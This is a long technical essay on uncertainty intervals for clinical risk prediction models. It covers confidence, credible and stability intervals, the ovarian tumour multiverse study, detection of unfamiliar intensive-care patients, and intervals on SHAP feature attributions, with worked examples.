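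All these checks work on groups of patients. De Jong and colleagues point out that separating the two parts well across a dataset does not guarantee separating them well for each patient. To test the split for individuals, a developer has to simulate outcomes from known risks, refit the model samples, and compare each patient's aleatoric part with the true p(1 − p). The simulation should include at least one pattern that the fitted model cannot represent, such as a risk that rises at both ends of a biomarker's range. Otherwise it will leave out the errors that all the model samples share, which the split is most likely to mislabel.

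## Reading the interval around a patient's risk

The 54-year-old in the CRASH example had a predicted risk of 0.59 (95% interval 0.477 to 0.693) of death or severe disability six months after a traumatic brain injury. The model's best estimate is that 59 of 100 people with the same predictor values will have that outcome. If the model has the right form and suits the setting, the development data are reasonably compatible with any share from about 48% to 69%.

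Values near the middle of the interval are more plausible than values near the ends. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve in the log-odds, half the probability lies between about 0.55 and 0.63. The prediction is about as precise as an outcome rate observed in 80 similar patients, according to the formula for effective sample size. Riley and colleagues point out that every value in the interval is a high risk. An interval from 0.081 to 0.891 would make it doubtful whether the model could inform a decision.

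### What the 95% does not mean

The 95% refers to the interval for the patient's risk, though a doctor might mistake it for the certainty of the outcome. Even at the top of the interval, where the risk is 0.693, about three in ten such patients avoid both death and severe disability. A 95% range for the outcome itself would have to include both possibilities, since neither has a probability of 95%. More development data would narrow the interval for the risk, but the outcome would remain uncertain.

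Each patient either has the outcome or does not, and the model gives all similar patients the same risk of 0.59, so it is also wrong to read the interval as containing 95% of them. The interval also leaves out differences in risk that the predictors miss, such as those due to an unrecorded injury. With millions of development patients, the interval would shrink almost to a point, but these differences would be just as large.

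The interval is too narrow even to predict the number of bad outcomes among the next 100 similar patients. If the risk p were known exactly, that number would still vary by chance, and the rate of bad outcomes would have a variance of p(1 − p)/100. Adding this to the variance from uncertainty about the risk gives a 95% range of about 45 to 73 patients, compared with 48 to 69 from the interval alone.

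The width of a 95% interval measures how precisely the developers estimated a risk. It doesn't measure how well the model separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and the 95% doesn't mean that the model is right 95% of the time. A model that gave every GUSTO-I patient the overall death rate of 0.070 would have a narrow 95% interval, from about 0.067 to 0.072, but it would not separate patients at all.

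The interval around a patient's risk covers only some sources of uncertainty, though it is easy to assume that it covers them all. Developers of an ordinary logistic regression such as CRASH can calculate an interval from the uncertainty in its coefficients. This calculation assumes that the model has the right predictors and the right shape for their effects. It also assumes that the new patient's hospital treats similar patients to those in the development data and measures the predictors in the same way.

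### Credible, confidence and stability intervals

Steyerberg notes that such ranges are called prediction, confidence, credible or uncertainty intervals. "Prediction interval" is a poor choice here because statisticians normally use it for a range that should contain a new observation. Riley and colleagues use "uncertainty interval" for both confidence and credible intervals, which is convenient, but a reader still needs to know which kind the developers calculated.

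A simple example shows where the methods agree and where they differ. Suppose a model's predicted risk for patients in shock is the death rate among the 28 such patients in the development data. The table gives the 95% intervals if seven of the 28 died and if none did. The credible interval assumes that every risk from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before seeing the data, and the confidence interval uses Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions.

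| Interval | What the 95% refers to | 7 of 28 died | 0 of 28 died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | Posterior probability, given the model, prior and data | 0.13 to 0.44 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Confidence | Share of intervals that contain the true risk over repeated samples | 0.13 to 0.43 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Stability | Share of refitted models' predictions | 0.11 to 0.43 | 0 to 0 |

The choice of method hardly matters with seven deaths, but with none, every bootstrap sample consists of survivors, so every refitted model predicts a risk of exactly zero. The stability interval correctly describes those models, but 28 survivors are not enough evidence to conclude that shock carries no risk of death.

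Riley and Collins avoid the term "confidence interval" for a different reason. The term implies that the interval probably contains a true risk, but they argue that an individual's true risk is hard to define because no fitted model is true. They ask only that a model be stable when developers repeat the same procedure on other samples from the same population.

There is a reasonable case for calling this a "confidence interval". Doctors know the term from clinical trials, the CRASH web tool uses it, and Altman and Andersen used it for bootstrapped risks in 1989. The interval can also contain a true value, the expected share of people with the same predictor values who have the outcome. The philosophical objection that no such value exists therefore seems weaker than the practical objection that bootstrap predictions can cluster around the wrong value.

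The lasso can cause this. Suppose the true risk for a patient in shock is 0.60, but the penalty shrinks the estimated effect of shock towards zero, so the refitted models give risks from 0.35 to 0.55. More bootstrap repetitions would estimate the ends of that range more precisely, but the range would still exclude 0.60. "Confidence interval" is a fair name when a method's intervals are known to contain the true value about as often as they should, as with ordinary logistic regression on plenty of data. For penalised regression and most machine learning, "stability interval" is a safer name.

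### Why nobody can check one patient's interval

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Checking whether the CRASH interval contains the patient's true risk would require knowing that risk, which the patient's outcome does not reveal. A good recovery is compatible with a risk of 0.477, 0.693 or values well outside the interval.

Following more people with identical predictor values would help, but estimating a risk near 0.59 to within two percentage points would take about 2,300 of them, and few combinations of predictor values are that common. Even with that many people, the researcher would have checked only one interval, while the 95% describes what happens over many intervals.

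In a simulation, the researcher sets the true risks and can measure coverage directly:

1. Choose a rule that gives every simulated patient a true risk.
2. Simulate a development dataset from that rule.
3. Build the model and calculate the interval for one chosen patient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 1,000 new datasets.
5. Count the intervals that contain the patient's true risk.

If coverage is 95%, the count will usually fall between about 936 and 964. For credible intervals, the guarantee is that 95% of them will contain the true risk if the model is right and the researcher also draws a new rule from the prior in each repetition. For one fixed rule, coverage can be higher or lower, especially when data are scarce and the prior gives that rule a low probability.

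A simulation shows how a method performs when the simulated world resembles the real one. The simulation should include a pattern that the model cannot fit, as should tests of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

For example, suppose a patient's true risk is 0.60, but the model has the wrong functional form and would estimate 0.50 even with unlimited data. If the standard error is 0.055, about the same as in the CRASH example, roughly 56% of the intervals contain 0.60. With four times as many patients, the standard error halves and only about 5% contain 0.60, because the intervals narrow around 0.50 instead of the true risk.

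### The interval around a calibration curve

When researchers test a published model on new patients, they can plot a calibration curve, which shows the observed outcome rate at each predicted risk. They usually smooth the curve and put a 95% confidence interval around it. The interval's width depends on how many new patients there are, how many had the outcome and how their predicted risks are spread out.

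In the breast cancer example from Riley and colleagues, women in a new population with a predicted recurrence risk of 0.2 had an interval for their actual risk of about 0.25 to 0.45, which lies entirely above the prediction. This may be chance, or the model may underestimate risk in the new population, perhaps because the patients differ or because a predictor has a different effect there. The interval from the development data cannot reveal this underestimation because it contains no information about the new population.

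The calibration interval is limited because it describes everyone with the same predicted risk as one group. A woman might have a predicted risk of 0.2 because of her age or because of a rare kind of tumour, and the interval would be the same. Like the ten patients in shock among 1,000 in the earlier example, the women with the rare tumour would hardly change the group's average. A large enough study would put a narrow interval around the curve, but that interval could be badly wrong for these women.

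Riley and colleagues suggest drawing separate curves for subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex or ethnic group. Each curve then uses fewer patients, so its interval is wider unless the study is very large. There would be far too few patients to draw a curve for every combination of predictor values.

A doctor would ideally have both intervals. The interval from the development data depends on how many similar patients were in that data, and the calibration interval shows whether the model's predicted risks are about right on average where it is now used. Suppose a hospital followed its own brain injury patients and found that those with a predicted risk of 0.59 had an actual risk of 0.40 to 0.46. The CRASH interval of 0.477 to 0.693 would then be a poor guide there, and the hospital should recalibrate the model before anyone quotes its predictions.

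### Ovarian tumours: 59,400 risks for each patient

The ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues shows how much uncertainty an interval can leave out when it reflects only the training sample. Doctors use the risk of malignancy to decide whether to refer a patient to a specialist cancer surgeon. The 100 test patients came from Leuven in Belgium, and 49 had a malignant tumour.

The preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors: age, the size of the tumour, the proportion of solid tissue, the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the tumour had small projections with blood flow. The researchers then varied three groups of choices:

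- **Modelling, 33 versions.** Of these, 27 were logistic regressions that differed in how they handled continuous predictors, selected predictors and used penalties. The other six were random forests and XGBoost models with different settings for the size of the trees.
- **Data, 6 versions.** These combined two ways of measuring tumour size and solid tissue with three ways of handling missing CA125 values.
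- **Population, 3 versions.** The training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö.

Barreñada and colleagues ran each of the 594 scenarios (33 × 6 × 3) on 100 random training samples, so every test patient received 59,400 predicted risks. They did this for training samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients. No hospital had 10,000 real patients, so they generated 100,000 synthetic patients for each hospital, designed to match the distributions and correlations in the real records.

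The table gives two averages over the 100 test patients. The first is the width of the range holding the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks. The second is how often a model differed from the majority on whether the patient's risk was at least 0.1, a common threshold for this decision. "Sample only" means 100 versions of the preferred model that differed only in their training patients.

| Training patients | 95% range, sample only | 95% range, all sources | Disagreement, sample only | Disagreement, all sources |
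|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

With 25 times as many patients, the range due to the training sample fell by about four fifths, while the full range fell by less than a sixth. The average c-statistic, the usual measure of discrimination, was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row and so did not reflect this difference. The ranges, which are also averages, varied widely between patients. With 10,000 training patients, the full range was about 0.06 for the most stable patient and covered nearly the whole scale for the least stable one. For some patients, half the models led to one decision and half to the other.

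Comparing 0.04 with 0.39 is slightly unfair, because 0.04 comes from logistic regression, the most stable of the three methods. The next table shows the average 95% range with 10,000 training patients when only one thing varied at a time.

| What varied | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample (100 samples) | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Data choices (6 versions) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
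| Hospital (3 versions) | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

For a random forest, changing only the training sample produced a range of 0.17, so part of the 0.39 is estimation uncertainty in the tree-based models. But even for logistic regression, changing the hospital or the data choices moved a patient's risk more than drawing a new training sample did. The ranges for hospital and data choices are probably too narrow, since three or six values seldom include the extremes that 100 would. Varying only the modelling choices gave a range of 0.11 among the logistic regressions and 0.18 among all 33 versions.

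### Whether all 594 scenarios deserve equal weight

The 95% range weights every scenario equally, so it depends on how many variants of each method the researchers included. Of the 33 modelling versions, 27 used logistic regression. If the researchers had tried 27 kinds of random forest and six regressions instead, the range would have been different for the same patients. It is therefore not a credible interval, and there is no reason to think that a patient's true risk has a 95% probability of lying inside it.

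Some scenarios are also hard to defend, because 12 of the 27 regressions cut continuous predictors such as age into two or four groups, which discards information. Barreñada and colleagues themselves note that experts discourage splitting predictors into two groups unnecessarily.

A more serious problem affects the 198 scenarios that replaced a missing CA125 value with the median among patients with the same diagnosis. A doctor can't do this for a new patient, because the diagnosis is what the model has to predict. CA125 was missing for 26 of the 100 test patients. If the researchers filled in those values the same way, the predictions for those patients relied partly on their actual diagnoses. That might explain why the highest c-statistic was 0.98 when the data choices varied, but no more than 0.95 when only the training sample or the modelling choices varied.

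How much weight these scenarios deserve depends on the question. Researchers who want to know how much published models might disagree should include the bad practices common in those models. A careful developer who wants to know how far to trust a new model should leave them out. The weight given to each hospital's model also depends on the question. A doctor in Leuven has little reason to use a model trained only in Rome, where half of the tumours were malignant, compared with 37% in Leuven and 23% in Malmö. But a doctor in a fourth city may have no more reason to choose one hospital's model than another's.

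Weighting the scenarios by performance would be an obvious improvement and would probably remove the worst models, some of which had no clinical utility by the study's measure. It would still leave many models that performed about equally well, and 100 test patients are too few to rank them.

Barreñada and colleagues name several limitations. They had no protocol fixed in advance, and the old records restricted which measurements and populations they could vary. They used the same six predictors throughout and tried fewer variants of the tree-based methods than of regression. They think the study most likely underestimated the full uncertainty, which is plausible for the predictors and the populations. However, the poor scenarios tend to raise the estimate. The researchers acknowledge that the high rate of malignancy does too, because risks have more room to vary when the outcome is common.

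The figure of 0.39 is therefore best read as a rough size for one problem. The tenfold growth of the ovarian range does not justify widening the CRASH interval tenfold. More generally, a large development sample can make an interval very narrow even when other defensible models give the same patient a quite different risk. Steyerberg, who also worked on the ovarian study, considers it impossible to measure uncertainty completely because there are too many possible models.

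### Why models can agree about an unfamiliar patient

The interval often becomes wide for a patient unlike anyone in the development data, but it can also become very narrow.

Suppose three model samples calculate a patient's log-odds as −2 + bx, where x is a blood test result and b is 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2. In the development data, x was never above 3. The table compares a patient whose result is within that range with one whose result is 10, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point.

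| Test result | Log-odds under the three models | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | −0.4, 0, 0.4 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 |
| x = 10 | 6, 8, 10 | 0.998, 0.9997, 0.99995 |

The models' log-odds vary five times as much for the unfamiliar patient, but their predicted risks are almost identical because they are all close to the maximum of 1. The narrow interval reflects an assumption shared by all three models that the effect of the test continues in a straight line far beyond the data.

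Tree-based models can agree for a different reason. A decision tree sorts patients by cut-offs such as "younger than 40", and it can only place those cut-offs between patients in its training data. If a forest was trained on adults, every tree will put a newborn on the same side of each age cut-off as the youngest adults, so the trees may agree closely even though they had no data on newborns.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved a related result in *Know Your Limits* for neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Such a network divides the space of predictor values into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. If one predictor keeps growing, the patient eventually enters a final region and stays there. The network's raw outputs then tend to plus or minus infinity, and its predicted probability approaches a fixed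 value. The same happens for every network in an ensemble, so the spread, entropy and mutual information of their predictions also approach fixed values.

The fixed level can be high. If half of the networks settle at a risk of 0 and half at 1, the ensemble will remain as uncertain as it can be. The result means only that uncertainty does not keep growing as a patient gets further from the data. The proof requires every output to respond to every predictor in the last region, and it does not cover yes/no predictors.

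### Tests on intensive-care patients

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether uncertainty estimates could identify unfamiliar patients. They trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using two American databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The models included deep ensembles, bootstrapped ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a variational Bayesian network. They scored each method by how often it assigned higher uncertainty to an unfamiliar patient than to a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

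In one test, the researchers multiplied a single predictor by 10 to 10,000, as a faulty device might. Most methods scored well below 0.5 and got worse as the error grew, because they became more certain about the corrupted patients. Among the models that predicted death, the only two exceptions were the variational network and an ensemble trained to keep its members different from one another. But the variational network predicted death poorly, with a c-statistic of 0.63, compared with about 0.85 for most other models.

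Another test left one group of patients out of the training data and included it in testing. The groups included newborns, emergency admissions and patients with particular diagnoses. In MIMIC-III, newborns were the only group that the methods could detect as different from the training data. When the models had not trained on emergency admissions, their c-statistic for these patients was only 0.71 to 0.74, and the uncertainty estimates gave almost no warning.

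These results are six years old, and later work has improved on some of them. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detection methods on eICU and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the MIMIC database used in the earlier work. When the training patients came from one database and the unfamiliar patients from the other, the best methods scored 0.99 or more. Methods that measured a patient's distance from the training patients generally did better than those that relied on the classifier's confidence.

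Patients from the same database were much harder to detect when they belonged to a group missing from the training data. In eICU, the best score reported was about 0.61 for models trained only on Caucasian patients and about 0.5 for models trained only on patients over 70. In MIMIC-IV, patients from other care units were easier to detect, with scores up to about 0.80.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* tested newborns again in 2026, using networks trained on other MIMIC-III patients. Mutual information scored 0.75 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.80 for a Bayesian network, and a modified measure raised the Bayesian network's score to 0.82. A score of 0.80 means that in one out of five comparisons between a newborn and another patient, the model's uncertainty was lower for the newborn, whereas a hospital could separate the two groups perfectly by date of birth. Toure and Stephens caution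 that they compared measures on particular datasets and do not claim that any of them reliably detects unfamiliar patients.

Developers should therefore publish the range of each predictor in their data, and software should check a new patient's values against those ranges before showing an interval. A distance measure can also flag unusual combinations, such as a very high heart rate with a very low temperature. Both checks can miss a patient who looks ordinary on every predictor but comes from a group in which the same values carry a different risk. Only outcomes from that group would reveal the difference.

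## Computing intervals on feature attributions

Developers often show a predicted risk with feature attributions, which measure how far each predictor moved the model's output for one patient. They can also compute intervals for these attributions by repeating any of several procedures, and the procedure they repeat determines what the interval means.

### SHAP values in a model with two predictors

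The best-known attributions are SHAP values, which build on Lloyd Shapley's method from the early 1950s for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. In a risk classifier, the players are the predictors, and the winnings are the difference between the classifier's output for a patient and a reference output.

Suppose a model uses only age and shock to predict death after a heart attack. The patient is 80 and in shock, and we compare them with a 60-year-old who is not in shock. The table gives the model's output for both people, for an 80-year-old who is not in shock, and for a 60-year-old who is.

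| Age | Shock | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| 80 | No | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| 60 | Yes | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| 80 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.60 |

If we change age first, the log-odds rise by 1.0. If we change shock first, changing age afterwards adds 1.4, because in this model age matters more for patients in shock. The SHAP value for age is the average of the two, 1.2. Changing shock adds 2.0 when we change it first and 2.4 when we change it second, so its SHAP value is 2.2.

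With p predictors, the SHAP value of predictor i is:

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S runs through every set of the other predictors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of predictors in S. v(S) is the model's output when the predictors in S have the patient's values and all others have reference values. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the predictors in which exactly those in S come before i. With two predictors, this share is one half for each S.

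In any order, the steps lead from the reference output to the patient's output, so they add up to the difference between the two. Averaging over orders keeps that total, which gives the additivity rule:

output = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ

φ₀ is the base value, the output for the reference. In the example, −3.0 + 1.2 + 2.2 = 0.4.

The rule also holds on the risk scale. Age adds 0.07 when it is included before shock and 0.33 when it is included after, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.20. The SHAP value for shock is 0.35, and adding both to the baseline risk of 0.05 gives the predicted risk of 0.60. An attribution of 1.2 and one of 0.20 can therefore describe the same predictor, patient and model.

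### Two ways to leave a predictor out

Developers normally compare a patient with many reference patients and average the results. The base value is then the model's average output for the reference patients. For a logistic regression without interactions, the attribution on the log-odds scale is simply:

φⱼ = bⱼ × (patient's value − average reference value)

For other models, the answer depends on how the software fills in the predictors outside S. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a removals firm's hiring model that recommends every man and no woman. The model ignores lifting ability, but all the good lifters in the data are men. Filling in missing values only from applicants who matched on the known ones gave a man who lifted well an attribution of 0.05 for his sex and 0.05 for his lifting. Filling them in from all applicants gave him 0.10 for his sex and 0 for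 his lifting.

Both calculations were exact, so repeating either would give the same numbers. An interval would have no width, and nobody could detect the disagreement from it. The rest of this section uses the definition that draws on all reference patients, under which a predictor the model ignores always gets an attribution of zero.

### Random sampling in the calculation

Twenty predictors have more than a million subsets, so software usually tries only some of them. A common method, KernelSHAP, makes copies of the patient's data, each with some values replaced by reference values. It runs the model on each copy and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The regression coefficients estimate the SHAP values.

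Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, replaced this regression with a Bayesian one, BayesSHAP, which gives a credible interval for each attribution. The interval is for the SHAP value that the same model would produce for the same patient after unlimited computation. They prove that the uncertainty shrinks to zero as the number of perturbed versions grows. Their planning formula implies that halving an interval's width takes about four times as many perturbed versions.

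The intervals were fairly accurate. Across 13 sets of tabular records and images, 95% intervals computed from 100 perturbed versions contained the value computed from 10,000 versions between 87.9% and 98.4% of the time.

However, running the computation for longer adds no information about patients. A developer could run BayesSHAP until the interval for shock was 0.001 wide, but a model built on the heart attack data would still have learned the effect of shock from only 28 people. For logistic regression, the formula above gives an interval of zero width immediately, even if the model was built on 50 patients.

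*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) adds a second component of attribution uncertainty. In its example, two patients have similar cholesterol and sodium intake and receive the same prediction, but cholesterol is the top predictor for one and sodium for the other because the boundary between the model's two classes is very irregular nearby. The method assigns higher uncertainty to attributions near such a boundary. The example is a useful warning against generalising from one patient's explanation to the next, but this method too takes the model as given.

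### Reference patients

Merrick and Taly show that the attribution against a whole reference group is the average of the attributions against each member of it. They call each comparison a single-reference game. If N references give attributions with standard deviation s, a 95% confidence interval for the average is:

average ± 1.96 × s / √N

In a test on a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an attribution of −10 rentals with 100 references, and the interval ran from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1, about a tenth as wide. As with BayesSHAP, the interval narrowed because the calculation became more precise, not because the model changed.

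The interval around an average attribution can be narrow even when the individual comparisons differ widely. In over 60% of the single-reference games, the hour had the largest attribution of any predictor, but its average attribution was close to zero because some of the values were positive and others negative. The attribution for a patient's blood pressure could also average close to zero if half of the reference patients had higher pressure and half had lower.

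The interval also doesn't account for the choice of reference group. In another example, a model gave a rejected loan applicant a score of 0.28. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When the comparison was with accepted applicants only, income and credit score rose to 0.02 and debt-to-income ratio to 0.03. The 95% intervals extended at most 0.0007 to either side, so changing the group moved these attributions by many times the interval's width. Either group is a valid choice, depending on the question. A doctor might likewise want to compare a patient with everyone who had a heart attack, or only with others of the same age.

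### Attributions across model samples

To include estimation uncertainty, developers have to repeat the attribution for many model samples, such as refitted bootstrap models or draws from a posterior. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) describes the Bayesian version. Each draw of a network's weights gives one set of attributions for the patient, so the posterior over weights produces a distribution over attributions.

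The average attribution across sampled networks may be a poor summary. Bykov and colleagues computed attributions for one image of a pair of trousers with many sampled networks and sorted the results into seven clusters, each with a different pattern of important pixels. Averaging over the clusters could highlight a pattern that few of the networks used.

For a medical risk classifier, a workable procedure is:

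1. Choose the output scale, either log-odds or risk.
2. Choose the reference patients, and use the same ones for every model sample.
3. For each model sample, calculate the patient's base value and all the attributions, and check that they add up to that model's output.
4. Save these numbers together as one row, along with the predicted risk.
5. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of every attribution, the base value and the risk.
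6. Report the share of model samples in which an attribution has the opposite sign from the original model's, and the share in which the order of the predictors differs.

The result is a stability interval for the attribution if the models come from bootstrapping, and a credible interval if they are posterior draws. The credible interval is conditional on the model, the prior, the data and the chosen reference patients.

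The scale matters in step 1. SHAP values are linear, so averaging them across model samples gives the SHAP values of the average output. On the risk scale, that output is the average risk, which is usually the number the doctor sees. On the log-odds scale, it is the average log-odds, which can correspond to a different risk. Patient B from the earlier example had a risk of 0.05 in half of the model samples and 0.55 in the other half. The average risk is 0.30, but the average log-odds is −1.37, which corresponds to a risk of 0.20.

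If developers drew new reference patients for each model sample, the interval would mix differences between models with differences between reference groups. Random sampling in the attribution calculation also adds to the spread. If an attribution has a standard deviation of 0.20 across models, and each calculation adds an independent numerical error with a standard deviation of 0.10, the computed attributions will have a standard deviation of √(0.20² + 0.10²), or about 0.22. More computation is worthwhile until the numerical error is small compared with the spread across models.

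Developers need the complete rows from step 4 to compare predictors. Suppose three model samples give attributions of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for age and, in the same order, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for kidney function. The two ranges mostly overlap, yet age has the larger attribution in every model. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own intervals in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*. The ends of two intervals can come from different versions of a model, so the proper comparison is the difference between the two attributions within each version.

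### Adding a few imaginary patients

Zhu and colleagues developed their method for decision trees and random forests whose structure should stay fixed, for example because doctors have already studied the tree. They ask how much an attribution could change if the data had contained a few more patients with unknown outcomes.

A tree sorts patients into end groups called leaves, and the predicted risk in a leaf is the share of its training patients who had the outcome. If 20 of 50 patients in a leaf had diabetes, the risk is 0.40. Adding two patients of unknown status would put the risk between 20/52 and 22/52, or 0.38 and 0.42. In a leaf with two cases among five patients, the same addition would put it between 0.29 and 0.57.

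The user chooses only the total number of imaginary patients. As long as the tree's splits and the reference patients stay fixed, each attribution is a weighted sum of the leaf risks, so the algorithm can place the imaginary patients one at a time in whichever leaf would move the attribution most. This gives the widest interval that the chosen number of patients could produce. A milder version averages over random placements.

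In one example, a tree predicted that a 21-year-old woman did not have diabetes. With two imaginary patients, the attributions for plasma glucose and body mass index had magnitudes of 0.133 to 0.141 and 0.122 to 0.135, and both lowered the predicted risk. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the order of the two is ambiguous, although both clearly outrank age, at 0.053 to 0.073. Their reading is cautious because they checked whether the intervals overlap, not how the two attributions differ within each version of the tree. For a 51-year-old whom the tree classed as diabetic, glucose ranked first by a wide margin, at 0.334 to 0.365.

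These intervals come from a what-if calculation and have no probability attached. The two imaginary patients in that calculation are a very small change to a dataset of 768. Moving to a hospital with different patients could change the leaf risks much more, and could also change which reference patients are suitable.

| What varies | Method | What it repeats | What the interval describes |
|---|---|---|---|
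| Random sampling in the calculation | BayesSHAP | Predictions for perturbed versions of one patient | Numerical error for one fixed model |
| Reference patients | Single-reference games | Comparisons with individual reference patients | Error in the average over one chosen group |
| Model samples | SHAP values across bootstrap models or posterior draws | The full set of attributions for each model | Estimation uncertainty in the attribution |
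| Data distribution | Interval-valued SHAP | Placements of a few imaginary patients in fixed trees | How far those patients could move the attribution |

### How attributions and the base value combine

Additivity links the spread of the attributions to the spread of the output. For each model sample, let d₀ be the distance of the base value from its average across samples, and let d₁ to dₚ be the same for the attributions. The output's distance from its own average is then d₀ + d₁ + … + dₚ. Squaring this sum gives the square of every term plus twice the product of every pair. Averaging over the model samples gives:

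Var(output) = Var(φ₀) + Var(φ₁) + … + Var(φₚ) + 2 × (sum of the covariances of all pairs)

The pairs include those with the base value. A covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together across model samples, and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises.

Because of the covariances, attribution intervals can be wide even when the risk is stable. Suppose a model uses two strongly correlated blood tests of kidney function, creatinine and urea. The lasso keeps only creatinine in half of the bootstrap samples and only urea in the other half. Whichever test it keeps has an attribution of 1.2 on the log-odds scale, and the base value is always −1. Each attribution is therefore 0 in half of the samples and 1.2 in the other half, but the log-odds is 0.2 and the risk is 0.55 in every sample.

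Predicted risk can also vary across model samples while the attributions stay the same. Suppose the attributions are 0.8 and 0.4 in every sample, but the base value is −2.2 in half of the samples and −0.2 in the other half. The log-odds is then −1.0 or 1.0, and the risk is 0.27 or 0.73.

| | Two tests trade places | Base value moves |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −1 | −2.2 or −0.2 |
| First attribution | 0 or 1.2 | 0.8 |
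| Second attribution | 1.2 or 0 | 0.4 |
| Predicted risk | 0.55 | 0.27 or 0.73 |
| Variance of the base value | 0 | 1 |
| Variances of the two attributions | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0 and 0 |
| Twice the covariances | −0.72 | 0 |
| Variance of the log-odds | 0 | 1 |

When two predictors measure nearly the same thing, developers can add their attributions within each model sample and report an interval for the sum. For the kidney tests, the sum is 1.2 in every sample. Reporting the sum is more informative than reporting two intervals from 0 to 1.2, from which a reader might conclude that kidney function has no clear role in the prediction.

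When the reference patients are fixed and the effects are stable, the base value usually varies between model samples because the intercept varies. The intercept can vary because the samples come from places with different outcome rates. In the ovarian tumour study, 23% of tumours were malignant in Malmö and 50% in Rome, a difference of about 1.2 in log-odds. Differences in the predictors would explain some of that gap, and differences in the intercept would have to explain the rest. A chart that shows intervals for the attributions but not for the base value omits this variation.

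### Coefficient intervals are not attribution intervals

Bayesian regression also produces credible intervals for coefficients, which readers can easily confuse with intervals for attributions. A coefficient describes the model's association between a predictor and the outcome, and it is the same for every patient, whereas an attribution depends on the patient's own value and on the reference patients.

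In the chemotherapy study, Fanconi and colleagues describe 27 of the 760 variables in their horseshoe model as "credibly correlated" with emergency visits and admissions, meaning that each variable's coefficient had a 95% credible interval that excluded zero. These include the number of days a patient had previously spent in hospital, with a median coefficient of 0.25, and albumin, a blood protein, with a median of −0.25.

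Suppose the 95% interval for hospital days ran from 0.15 to 0.35 per standard deviation. The formula for logistic regression then gives these attribution intervals:

| Patient's previous hospital days | Attribution interval (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above the reference average | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| At the reference average | 0 to 0 |
| 0.5 standard deviations below it | −0.18 to −0.08 |

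All three rows come from the same coefficient interval. The middle row has zero width because multiplying an uncertain coefficient by zero gives zero, not because the developers know the effect of hospital days exactly.

If none of the 760 variables had any effect, about 38 ordinary 95% confidence intervals would still exclude zero by chance, which is more than the 27 found here. The horseshoe prior should make such chance findings much rarer, so the 27 are probably better supported than that comparison implies. The other 733 variables aren't necessarily irrelevant. If creatinine and urea can replace each other, for example, both coefficients may have intervals that include zero even though their combined effect is clear.

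The ordinary lasso's coefficient lay inside the horseshoe model's interval for 19 of the 27 variables. This compares the two methods but does not measure coverage, because the lasso also shrinks its coefficients and its estimates are not the true values.

### Tests of interval quality in 2025 and 2026

Attribution intervals, like risk intervals, are hard to test on real data because the true values are unknown. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel, 2025) therefore tests RuleSHAP, its method for computing SHAP values from every posterior draw, mainly by simulation.

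RuleSHAP first uses a random forest to find yes/no rules, such as "over 52 and female". It then fits a Bayesian regression on the rules and the original predictors, with a type of horseshoe prior. If the forest and the regression used the same outcomes, the intervals would be too narrow because they wouldn't account for the rules having been selected to fit those outcomes. The same happens when a bootstrap skips the selection of predictors. Spadaccini and colleagues reduce this problem in RuleSHAP by growing the forest on simulated outcomes.

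A simulation compared how often 95% intervals for SHAP values excluded zero under three Bayesian methods: RuleSHAP, HorseRule (an earlier rule-based model) and BART (which adds up many small trees). The outcome was continuous, and about 80% of its variation was random. Five of the ten predictors had real effects, and the other five were noise. Each method was fitted to 100 datasets at each of three sizes, from 500 to 3,000 people.

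An ideal method's intervals would rarely exclude zero for noise predictors and often exclude it for real ones. RuleSHAP did best on both counts. BART was worst at separating the two groups and underestimated its uncertainty, so attaching SHAP values to a Bayesian model isn't enough to produce trustworthy intervals.

Under the definition the researchers chose, missing values are filled in from everyone, so the true attributions of the noise predictors are zero. Filling them in from matching people would have made those attributions nonzero, because all ten predictors were correlated.

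The researchers also fitted RuleSHAP to data from 10,000 people in a Dutch health study, with blood pressure and cholesterol as outcomes. They included four columns of random numbers among the predictors. All four had attributions near zero, with intervals that included zero.

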